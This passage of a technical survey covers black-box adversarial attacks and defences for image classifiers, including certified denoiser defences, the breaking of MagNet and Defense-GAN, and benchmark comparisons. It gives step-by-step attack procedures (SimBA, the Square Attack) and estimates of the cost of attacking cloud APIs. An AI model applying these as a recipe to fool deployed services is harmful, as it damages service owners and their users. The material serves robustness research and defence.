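2. Freeze its decoder D and treat the decoder and classifier together as one black box, f(D(z)). On CIFAR-10 its input z has k = 192 values, the same number that AutoZOOM searched.
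3. Add noise to a training image, then apply the denoiser and the encoder E to get a code z. Change each value of z in turn and query the classifier to measure the gradient a of the loss with respect to the code.
4. Treat a as a constant and differentiate aᵀE(N(x + δ)) in the usual way, then update the denoiser and encoder.
5. After training, pass many noisy copies of each new image through the whole chain and return the most common answer.

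Measuring every value of the 192-dimensional code takes 193 queries per image, compared with 3,073 without the autoencoder. An estimate from 192 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.71 with the true gradient, because random directions overlap. The code is small enough that the defender, unlike AutoZOOM, can estimate the gradient one coordinate at a time.

The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 classifier. The three black-box columns use 192 directions or coordinates per estimate.

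| Radius | True gradients, no autoencoder | True gradients, autoencoder | Random directions, no autoencoder | Random directions, autoencoder | Coordinates, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.80% | 75.97% | 44.81% | 63.13% | 72.23% |
| 0.25 | 51.74% | 59.12% | 19.16% | 45.69% | 54.87% |
| 0.50 | 30.22% | 38.50% | 5.06% | 27.84% | 35.50% |
| 0.75 | 11.87% | 18.18% | 0.30% | 10.89% | 16.37% |

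At radius 0.25, adding the autoencoder raised certified accuracy from 19.16% to 45.69% with the same estimator. Measuring every coordinate raised it further, to 54.87%. With only 20 random directions, the autoencoder version reached 29.57%, well above the direct version with 192 directions.

Some of this gain is unrelated to gradient estimation, because the autoencoder also helped when the defender had true gradients. In that setting, adding it and training only the denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 51.74% to 55.61%, and training the encoder as well raised it to 59.12%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder provides extra smoothing. They did not compare it with plain shrinking and enlarging, which had done nearly as well as a trained decoder in many attacks, so the results do not show how much the defender gains from learning the projection.

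The code could probably be even smaller, since halving it to 96 values lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point with true gradients. Pre-training the denoiser on images lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 54.87% to 42.61%. Zhang and colleagues think the pre-trained denoiser gets stuck in a poor solution.

ZO-AE-DS also worked on a network that reconstructs MNIST digits from incomplete measurements. Under an L2 perturbation of length 2, the network's typical error per pixel was 0.493 without protection, 0.262 with the direct method and 0.217 with ZO-AE-DS.

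The main obstacle is the number of queries. Training made 600 passes over the data. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 193 queries per image in each pass, that comes to about 5.8 billion queries, which would cost roughly $14 million at Clarifai's 2018 price. Each pass took 29 minutes on one graphics card, so a full run would take about 12 days. The method is therefore realistic only for a defender with free, fast access to the model, such as a contractor working for its owner. The finished system also needs many queries for each image it classifies.

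### Larger images and the cost of the bottleneck

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 photographs, and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet at 224 × 224. The codes had 576 values for STL-10 and 1,152 for ImageNet, making them 48 and 131 times smaller than the images.

| Dataset | Radius | True gradients, no autoencoder | True gradients, autoencoder | Coordinates, autoencoder |
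|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 0 | 53.36% | 54.26% | 45.67% |
| STL-10 | 0.50 | 21.61% | 34.85% | 26.70% |
| ImageNet subset | 0 | 89.33% | 71.07% | 63.60% |
| ImageNet subset | 0.50 | 68.87% | 53.60% | 43.13% |

The autoencoder still helped a great deal on STL-10, where the direct black-box method reached only 38.60% accuracy and 9.58% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. On the ImageNet subset, the autoencoder lowered ordinary accuracy by 18 points even with true gradients, and estimating the gradient by queries lowered it by another 7.5, so most of the loss came from the bottleneck. The paper labels its weaker black-box run on ImageNet inconsistently, so it is unclear whether that run used the autoencoder. The gain from the autoencoder at this size is therefore unknown.

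AutoZOOM avoids this loss because only the perturbation must fit into its small space, whereas in ZO-AE-DS the classifier's entire input must pass through the code. A larger code would keep more detail, but a code of 9,408 values, the number QEBA used, would require 9,409 queries per image at every step. A defender could instead keep the denoised image at full resolution and use the decoder only to choose directions for the estimate, as QEBA does, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this.

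The certified radii also cover smaller changes per value on large images. A perturbation of length 0.75 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 photograph changes each value by about half an intensity level. CGBA's median untargeted perturbation against an undefended ResNet-50 was slightly longer, at 0.9 after 10,000 queries.

#### A denoiser that keeps fine detail

In *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023) replaced the denoiser with a UNet, a network that shrinks an image in stages and then enlarges it again. Direct connections between matching stages carry fine detail past the narrow middle. They also added two training terms that bring the classifier's outputs on denoised images closer to its outputs on clean ones. ZO-RUDS uses this denoiser without an autoencoder, and ZO-AE-RUDS adds one. The table shows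 their results, including their own runs of the earlier methods.

| Method | Estimate | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | STL-10, accuracy | STL-10, radius 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct method of 2022 | random directions | 42.34% | 18.12% | 37.59% | 21.23% |
| ZO-AE-DS | coordinates | 70.90% | 53.45% | 44.78% | 33.41% |
| ZO-RUDS | random directions | 77.89% | 58.92% | 58.20% | 47.83% |
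| ZO-AE-RUDS | coordinates | 79.87% | 61.32% | 68.29% | 57.93% |

On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder made little difference to the new method. When both versions used random directions, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 was 58.92% without it and 58.23% with it. A better denoiser and loss thus overcame most of the difficulty that had been solved in 2022 by using the autoencoder's low-dimensional space. On the larger STL-10 images, the version with the autoencoder was still about ten points ahead.

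ZO-AE-RUDS may beat ZO-AE-DS mainly because of its two added loss terms rather than its UNet. When Verma and colleagues trained the UNet with cross-entropy alone, it reached 54.90% at radius 0.25, almost the same as the 54.87% that ZO-AE-DS originally achieved.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. At radius 0.75 on CIFAR-10, ZO-AE-RUDS had a higher certified accuracy with 20 queries per estimate (30.23%) than with 192 (23.21%). The rerun of the denoiser trained with true gradients reached 40.89% at radius 0.5, compared with 30.22% in the 2022 paper. Differences of a few points between these methods therefore mean little, but the gain over the direct method of 2022 is far larger.

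### Removing perturbations from the input

An input-cleaning defence assumes that natural images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images, and that perturbations push images off it. If so, a network trained only on clean images should move a perturbed image back to that surface.

#### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) used autoencoders in two roles. A detector rejects an image if the autoencoder rebuilds it poorly, or if the classifier's scores differ too much between the original and rebuilt versions. A reformer replaces every remaining image with its rebuilt version before classification. When the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence, MagNet kept accuracy above 99% on MNIST against nine of ten attacks.

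MagNet hardly compresses the image. Its MNIST reformer reduces 784 values to 588, and its CIFAR-10 autoencoder has three convolutional layers and no downsampling. So if MagNet removes perturbations, it does so by learned filtering rather than by forcing the image through a small code.

Meng and Chen found that accuracy fell to 0% when the attacker knew the autoencoder's weights, so they trained several different autoencoders and chose one at random for each use. This kept accuracy at 80% against an attacker who knew everything except the weights.

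In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) got past the random choice of autoencoders without knowing the defender's autoencoders. They trained 32 of their own and searched for perturbations that fooled the classifier behind all of them while staying below the detection thresholds. These perturbations also worked on the defender's autoencoders. Targeted attacks succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The mean L2 distortion was only 2.25 on MNIST and 0.45 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.64 and 0.30 for an undefended classifier.

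They also broke APE-GAN, which cleans images with a generator, in every case. Cleaning the adversarial images moved them farther from the originals.

#### Defense-GAN

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) forces images into a small space using a GAN's generator G, trained on clean images. For each input x, the defence searches for the code z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖² and passes G(z) to the classifier instead of x. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting codes. Too many steps can weaken the defence, because a closer match eventually reproduces some of the perturbation.

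In the black-box tests, the attacker trained a surrogate on 150 images and others labelled by querying the target, then used one large gradient step on the surrogate to change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On MNIST, accuracy was 88 to 94% with Defense-GAN, 46 to 76% with MagNet and 21 to 81% with no defence. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, accuracy with Defense-GAN was only 37 to 61%. Against attackers who had the weights, Defense-GAN kept accuracy on MNIST at 91% or higher. Samangouei and colleagues attributed this partly to the difficulty of differentiating through hundreds of search steps.

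Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argued in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that such difficulty does not make a model robust. They showed that, for a given digit x, the generator can often produce an image G(z) that looks like x but gets another label. A perfect search would return that image unchanged, so the defence fails in principle, but Defense-GAN's imperfect search often changes the image enough to undo the attack. To attack the defence as implemented, they ran it forwards but used the derivative of a simpler function when computing gradients. This reduced accuracy to 55%.

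The same technique reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans images with a different kind of generative model, from a reported 46% to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained model did not make it more robust.

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017, revised 2019) completed the attack on Defense-GAN by searching the generator's codes. The attack looks for a code z that maximises the classifier's average error on G(z) plus a little random noise, while keeping G(z) close to the photograph. The noise makes the attack tolerate the small shifts that the defence's search introduces. Accuracy fell to 3%, or 5% with the settings recommended in the original paper. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also describes Defense-GAN as broken by this work.

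The limit on these perturbations was a total L2 distance of about 4, which is generous compared with the mean of 1.64 that Carlini and Wagner needed against an undefended MNIST classifier. However, the attack in the original Defense-GAN tests could change an image by up to 8.4, so the defence had appeared to resist larger perturbations than the ones that broke it.

The attacks on MagNet and Defense-GAN used model weights or surrogate models, so they do not show how many queries a black-box attacker would need. But a black-box attacker never has to differentiate through the defence, so being hard to differentiate does not protect Defense-GAN from one. A certificate from randomised smoothing, by contrast, covers every perturbation within its radius, including those from an attacker who knows the whole system.

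Jalal and colleagues found a better defensive use for the generator. They searched for pairs of codes whose images look alike but get different predictions, and trained the classifier on those pairs together with ordinary adversarial examples. On MNIST, with an L2 limit of 1.5, accuracy under attack rose to 96.26%, from 91.88% for the best earlier method. Searching the smaller space of codes makes it easier to find training examples that the classifier gets wrong, but the method needs a generator that covers the real images well.

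### How compression can create a weakness

A defence that discards information may also introduce new weak points. Any linear compression from d values to k maps many different inputs to the same k values, so some changes to the input do not affect the output. Two papers from 2025 examine related weaknesses, one in compressed data and the other in compressible networks.

#### About k² queries defeat a linear sketch

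*The Cost of Compression* (Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) studies attacks on sketches. A sketch multiplies an input v by a fixed matrix A to get k numbers, which a program uses to estimate some property of v, in this case its L2 length. The attacker does not know A and sees only the program's answers.

1. Build each query from one large value, varied around a threshold, plus fresh Gaussian noise uⱼ spread over more than k² other positions.
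2. Record φⱼ = +1 if the program reports a length above the threshold and −1 otherwise.
3. Add up φⱼuⱼ over all r queries and rescale the sum to length 1.

This is the same sum that HopSkipJump uses to estimate a gradient from labels. It works because the sketch's estimate of each noise vector's effect is slightly off. When the estimate is too high, the answer is a little more likely to be +1, so the errors add up in one direction. Ignoring logarithms, the total error grows in proportion to r/k, while the length of the sum grows only as √r. Their ratio is √r/k, which becomes large once r is well above k².

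Ahmadian and colleagues proved that after about k² queries, either a substantial share of the program's answers have been wrong or the attacker has an input that the best possible estimator badly misjudges. This holds for any matrix A and any way of answering. The rate is the best possible, because for two standard kinds of sketch, programs that add noise to their answers can stay accurate for about k² queries. An attacker who could not use the answers would need exponentially many queries in k.

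The theorem does not directly apply to image classifiers. It concerns a linear map and the estimation of a length, and it shows only that the best estimator for the attack's queries fails, not that every estimator does. Its rate also doesn't predict how many queries real attacks need. At that rate, attacking a classifier with 150,528 input values would take about 23 billion queries, but real attacks succeed with thousands. Classifiers must therefore have much larger weaknesses than the one in the proof. Ahmadian and colleagues raise the connection to classifiers as an open question, and suggest adding unpredictable noise to the input or to the network's internal values.

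#### Compressible networks have a few very sensitive directions

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, examined networks whose weights are easy to compress, not networks that receive compressed images. A layer is compressible if a few of its neurons or singular values dominate the rest. The singular values are the factors by which the layer stretches inputs along perpendicular directions.

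Suppose a layer has 100 singular values whose squares add up to 100. If they are all equal, each is 1 and the layer stretches no input. If one holds everything, it is 10, and a perturbation along that direction comes out ten times as large. Barsbey and colleagues proved a general bound for this effect:

largest stretch ≤ (1 − ε)/(1 − β) · (√h/m) · ‖W‖

Here h is the number of singular values, m is the number of dominant ones, ε is the share of the singular values' total that comes from the others, β is how far the smallest dominant value falls below the largest, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the summed squared weights. With ‖W‖ fixed, the bound rises as m falls. The bound can be loose. In the example with one dominant value, it is 100 when the true stretch is 10.

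An upper bound like this limits how fragile a network can be but does not prove that a compressible one is fragile. The evidence for that comes from experiments in which ResNet-18 and transformer networks lost accuracy under attack as they were made more compressible. Adversarial training did not remove the effect. In a small network with two hidden layers, the correlation between the bound and the measured loss of robustness was 0.947.

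These results are more relevant to an owner who prunes a classifier to reduce the computation it needs. They are not evidence against a front end such as ZO-AE-DS, which leaves the classifier's weights unchanged. More compressible networks also became more vulnerable to universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many different images. Such networks may therefore also be easier targets for a fixed decoder, which relies on directions that many images share. This possibility is untested because the main experiments used attacks with access to the weights.

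## How the methods compare under equal conditions

The attacks in the table below all search over a vector that a fixed rule or a network turns into an image or a perturbation. Most use a search method taken from pixel attacks such as NES and HopSkipJump. These attacks differ in almost everything else, so their published results are hard to compare.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Projection trained on | Space searched | Limit on the image | Surrogate needed |
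|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoZOOM | scores | photographs | 3,072 values | L2 penalty, no fixed limit | no |
| QEBA | labels | nothing, or surrogates' gradients | 9,408 values | smallest L2 | only for principal components |
| NonLinear-BA | labels | surrogates' gradients | 9,408 values | smallest L2 | yes |
| PSBA | labels | surrogates' gradients | 9,408 values, decoded to a coarse grid | smallest L2 | yes |
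| TREMBA | scores | success in fooling surrogates | 1,568 values | L∞ | yes |
| BASES | scores | nothing | 20 weights | L∞ | yes, up to 20 |
| AdvFlow | scores | photographs | as many values as the generated image | L∞ | no |
| Latent-HSJA | labels | faces | 9,216 values | none on pixels | no |
| LGC | labels | photographs | autoencoder code | smallest L2 | possibly, to find a starting point |
| Attack on diffusion codes | scores | captioned pictures | 3,136 values | none on pixels | no |

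"Smallest L2" means that the attack keeps shrinking the perturbation until its queries run out, and the tester then checks how small it became.

The attackers also start with different knowledge. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks in *SoK* and sorted them by what the model returns, how much data the attacker has and how closely that data resembles the model's training data. They placed AutoZOOM, AdvFlow, NonLinear-BA and PSBA in the category with the closest resemblance. They found no attacks designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the model's, although they consider this perhaps the most realistic case. A few of the tests described earlier come close to it, such as the one in which a decoder trained on faces helped attack a bird classifier.

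Many services also return less information than score-based attacks rely on. Clarifai's models, for example, return scores for at most 200 classes, so an attacker may not see the target class's score. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong score-based attack to a model that returns only its top score, but an attack that used only the label mostly did better.

### Why published query counts rarely compare

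Many papers average the number of queries over successful attacks only, which favours a method that fails on difficult images. Suppose two methods attack the same 100 images, half easy and half hard, with a cap of 10,000 queries per image.

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy images | solves 50, with 400 queries each | solves 50, with 300 queries each |
| Hard images | solves none | solves 49, with 1,500 queries each |
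| Success rate | 50% | 99% |
| Mean queries, successes only | 400 | 894 |
| Total queries, including failures | 520,000 | 98,500 |
| Total queries per success | 10,400 | 995 |

Method A appears to need less than half as many queries, but it is slower on the easy images and uses ten times as many queries per success. The comparison also depends on the query cap. With a cap of 1,000, both methods would solve only the easy images, and they would use 1,400 and 1,300 total queries per success.

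The same effect appears in the comparison of TREMBA with a Square Attack that started from a perturbation built on 20 surrogates. On VGG19, the Square Attack averaged 34 queries and TREMBA 92, but these averages apparently cover only successful attacks. The Square Attack succeeded on 64.7% of images and TREMBA on 89.2%. If each failure is counted as the full 500 queries, the Square Attack used about 307 queries per success and TREMBA 153. On DenseNet-121, TREMBA's average was almost three times the Square Attack's, but counting failures this way gives about 120 queries per success for both.

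#### Different limits and classifiers

The type of limit can change the result as much as the choice of attack. *Back in Black* reports that the untargeted Square Attack on ResNet-50 needed an average of 73 queries with an L∞ limit of 0.05, but 616 with an L2 limit of 5. On a 224 × 224 image, that L∞ limit is much looser than the L2 limit, because it allows changes with an L2 length of up to 19.4. The classifier matters as well, since the Square Attack needed 197 queries on Inception-v3 with the same L∞ limit.

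Loose limits also make untargeted attacks so easy that the results don't separate good methods from bad ones. In tests by Suya and colleagues, about 35% of Square Attacks on Inception-v3 succeeded on the first query, which only adds random noise. They recommend testing targeted attacks, tighter limits and adversarially trained models.

#### Small samples and uneven tuning

The ImageNet tests of AutoZOOM, QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA each used 50 images or image pairs. For a method with a 90% success rate, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 50 images and about 2 with 1,000. Testing both methods on the same images removes some of this noise, but a lead of a few points in a 50-image test is still weak evidence that one method is better. Zheng and colleagues tested five images from each ImageNet class and found that results varied widely even within a class.

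Researchers also tend to know their own method better than its rivals. When Khine and colleagues ran CGBA-H, for example, they ended with perturbations five times as large as those its designers had reported.

Two tests of RayS, the label-only attack that tries signs in blocks, gave very different results, and neither is a safe guide to how well the attack works. In the PSBA paper, an improvised targeted version succeeded on 2% of images with a very loose L∞ limit of 0.30. In BlackboxBench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, targeted RayS succeeded more than 70% of the time with a limit of 0.03, even against defended models. BlackboxBench allowed ten times as many queries, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Its figure is also surprisingly high, because the Square Attack, which uses scores, seldom fooled defended models in tests by Djilani and colleagues, though those tests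 used half the limit.

### Two rivals without a trained decoder

SimBA and the Square Attack are both random searches, which keep any change that helps and never estimate a gradient.

SimBA takes its directions from a fixed set of orthogonal patterns, which can be single colour values of individual pixels or cosine waves that cover the whole image.

1. Pick an unused pattern at random.
2. Add a small amount ε of it to the image and query the model. Keep the change if the correct class's score falls.
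3. Otherwise subtract the same amount and query again. Keep that change if it helps, or leave the image as it was.
4. Repeat with another pattern until the label changes.

Each SimBA step takes one or two queries. Because the patterns are perpendicular and each has length 1, T accepted steps of size ε produce a perturbation with an L2 length of ε√T, ignoring any clipping. With ε = 0.2, 400 accepted steps give a length of 4. The attacker can restrict the patterns to low frequencies, which makes the search space smaller without any training.

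The Square Attack changes many pixels at once. Under an L∞ limit of ε, it first divides the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide and shifts each colour channel in each stripe up or down by ε. It then repeats three steps.

1. Choose a random position for a square patch, and choose up or down at random for each of the three colours.
2. Set the whole patch to the original image plus or minus ε in each colour, and query the model.
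3. Keep the patch if the loss falls, and discard it otherwise.

A patch 50 pixels wide changes up to 7,500 colour values with one query. On a 224 × 224 image, it has 30,625 possible positions and eight combinations of colour changes, so the attack chooses among about 245,000 changes rather than all possible patterns. The patches get smaller as the attack goes on, and later ones can overlap earlier ones and add finer detail. The attack therefore gets much of the benefit of a coarse grid without being restricted to one.

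The Square Attack changes every value by exactly the L∞ limit, except where clipping at black or white reduces the change. It therefore avoids the disadvantage that smooth perturbations such as AutoZOOM's have under this limit. For L2 limits, it uses pairs of patches with opposite signs, each strongest at its centre.

#### Giving the rival the same surrogates

In published results, an attack called ODS-RGF, which takes its directions from surrogates' gradients, had outperformed a Square Attack that used no surrogates. Suya and colleagues tested whether this lead would hold if the Square Attack had the same four surrogates. They added the surrogates in the simplest possible way. The attacker first submits a perturbation that fools the surrogates, and runs the Square Attack only if that perturbation fails against the target model.

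| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, no surrogates | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after a surrogate attempt | 100% | 117 |

The surrogates cut the Square Attack's query count by a factor of 20 and reversed the ranking. Any attack that trains its decoder on surrogates should therefore be compared with one that also starts from them. The TREMBA paper gave surrogate starts to NES and P-RGF but not to the Square Attack. The later comparison on VGG19 and DenseNet-121 started the Square Attack from 20 surrogates, and TREMBA still had the higher success rate on both classifiers after training on only four. This is good evidence that a trained decoder helps in targeted attacks on ordinary models.

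### What the independent comparisons found

*Back in Black* compiled published results for 20 attacks without rerunning any of them. For each attack, it recorded whether success required causing a misclassification, staying within a query limit and staying within a perturbation limit. These records help identify some misleading comparisons. For example, ZO-ADMM's reported success rate on Inception-v3 was 100%, compared with 92.2% for the Square Attack under an L2 limit of 5, but ZO-ADMM did not have to meet any fixed limit. The classification is not fully reliable, because it lists TREMBA as having no query limit although TREMBA's tests stopped at 50,000 queries.

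The table gives the compiled results for untargeted attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.05. PPBA (projection and probability-driven black-box attack) searches low frequencies and favours the kinds of step that have worked so far.

| Attack | Help used | Classifier | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | surrogates and a trained decoder | ResNet-34 | 100% | 27 |
| Square Attack | none | ResNet-50 | 100% | 73 |
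| P-RGF | a surrogate's gradient | ResNet-34 | 100% | 328 |
| P-RGF | a surrogate's gradient | ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 388 |
| PPBA | fixed low frequencies | ResNet-50 | 96.6% | 481 |

P-RGF needed similar numbers of queries on the two classifiers, so the difference between the classifiers probably does not explain TREMBA's lead. But the lead is little evidence of how well searching TREMBA's latent space works, because TREMBA often succeeds with its first query at this limit. The Square Attack, which uses no surrogate or training, needed at most three times as many queries as TREMBA and far fewer than PPBA. On Inception-v3, PPBA succeeded on 67.9% of images, against 99.7% for the Square Attack. Fixed low frequencies help under L2 limits but are a weaker choice under L∞ limits.

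#### BlackboxBench

BlackboxBench reran the attacks itself. It originally covered 25 query-based attacks, and a later update raised the number to 29. Its main ImageNet tests used 1,000 images, one from each class, with ResNet-50 as the target. The perturbation limits were 0.03 for L∞ and 3 for L2, and the query limits were 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones. Zheng and colleagues used the original papers' settings where they existed and otherwise searched for good ones. They averaged query counts over successful attacks only, so the averages need to be read alongside the success rates.

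Among the label-only attacks, QEBA, NonLinear-BA and PSBA reduced the perturbation at similar rates as the number of queries grew, although QEBA can work without training and the other two rely on trained networks. This agrees with the PSBA paper's own ImageNet tests, where PSBA and QEBA also ended with similar results. All three attacks succeeded in around 40% of targeted attacks on defended models. Their ranking against random searches such as RayS under an L∞ limit is unclear, because BlackboxBench puts the gradient-based attacks ahead in one place and the random searches ahead in another.

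In the original score-based tests, the Square Attack, CGAttack and MCG had the highest success rates and the lowest query counts. CGAttack and MCG both use surrogate models, and CGAttack trains a generator on them. SimBA was among the weaker attacks. AdvFlow reached a high success rate but needed many queries per image, which is consistent with its slow results on ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers.

The update added BASES and P-RGF, which joined CGAttack and MCG as the fastest attacks. BASES and P-RGF use surrogates but train no generator. The advantage all four share is therefore access to surrogates, and BlackboxBench does not separate this from the benefit of training. Baoyuan Wu, who co-authored the benchmark, also helped develop CGAttack, so CGAttack's ranking is not entirely independent. Surrogates saved many queries at looser L∞ limits, but at the tightest limit tested, 1/255, they did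 not help MCG fool more images than the Square Attack, and both succeeded on 31% of images.

BlackboxBench includes neither AutoZOOM nor TREMBA. In an indirect comparison on ImageNet under L∞ limits, AutoZOOM does much worse than the Square Attack. Huang and Zhang found that AutoZOOM did worse than NES on ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and BlackboxBench found that NES did worse than the Square Attack. With a limit of 32/255, NES failed on 21% of images, while every other attack in that test succeeded on all images.

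Most of these rankings also come from tests on older convolutional networks. Zheng and colleagues found that the Vision Transformer and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, were harder to attack with most methods than ResNet-50 or VGG19. A decoder that outperforms other methods on a ResNet may not do so on these newer models.

#### Tests from 2025

*TransferBench* (2025) tested attacks that combine several surrogates, including BASES, in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It varied the surrogates and targets, added robust models, and included simpler attacks that never use queries to improve a perturbation. The existing methods did not generalize well to the harder settings, and using queries to improve the perturbation helped little or not at all. This weakens the case for searching over surrogate weights, even though BASES needed only two or three queries in its original tests. *TransferBench*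 did not test TREMBA, so it does not show whether searching TREMBA's code helps in the same settings.

*Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) tested attacks directly on cloud services. It found them less effective than in published results, which report success rates of over 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, and attributed the difference to several common mistakes in how researchers measure efficiency. Most earlier tests of learned projections on such services were too small to show how effective the projections are.

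The ranking also changes when the target model is robust. Djilani and colleagues found that the Square Attack overtook TREMBA on defended models, and they argue that conclusions from tests on weak defences do not hold for stronger ones.

### When training a decoder pays for itself

A trained decoder can still be cheaper for an attacker who has suitable surrogates and many images to attack. In the targeted tests on MobileNetV2, TREMBA averaged 1,210 queries per image, compared with 10,048 for P-RGF with the same surrogates. At Clarifai's 2018 price, the 8,838 queries saved would be worth about $21 per image, or about $21,000 over 1,000 images. Training the decoder takes a lot of computation, but it happens only once, on the attacker's own machine, and requires no queries to the attacked service.

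How much TREMBA saves depends on the method it is compared with. On VGG19, where P-RGF had a surrogate of similar design, TREMBA used only 1,409 fewer queries per image than P-RGF, a saving of about $3.40. TREMBA also needs a separate network for each target class, so an attacker who wants a different wrong class for every image would spend far more on training and might never recover the cost.

Some preparation also uses queries. For example, PSBA needs at least 40,000 to choose its grid size. If the chosen size saved 500 queries per image, the attacker would need to attack about 80 images to make up for the initial 40,000.

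The amount of computation during an attack can matter more than the number of queries when the attacker has a copy of the model locked inside secure hardware and can query it freely. Suya and colleagues compared RayS with a label-only attack that runs Bayesian optimisation in a low-dimensional space, using a statistical model of past results to choose each new query. The Bayesian attack succeeded more often when queries were few, but RayS succeeded far more often in the same running time. BASES also needs a lot of computation because it optimises a new perturbation for every query, whereas TREMBA needs only one pass through its decoder.
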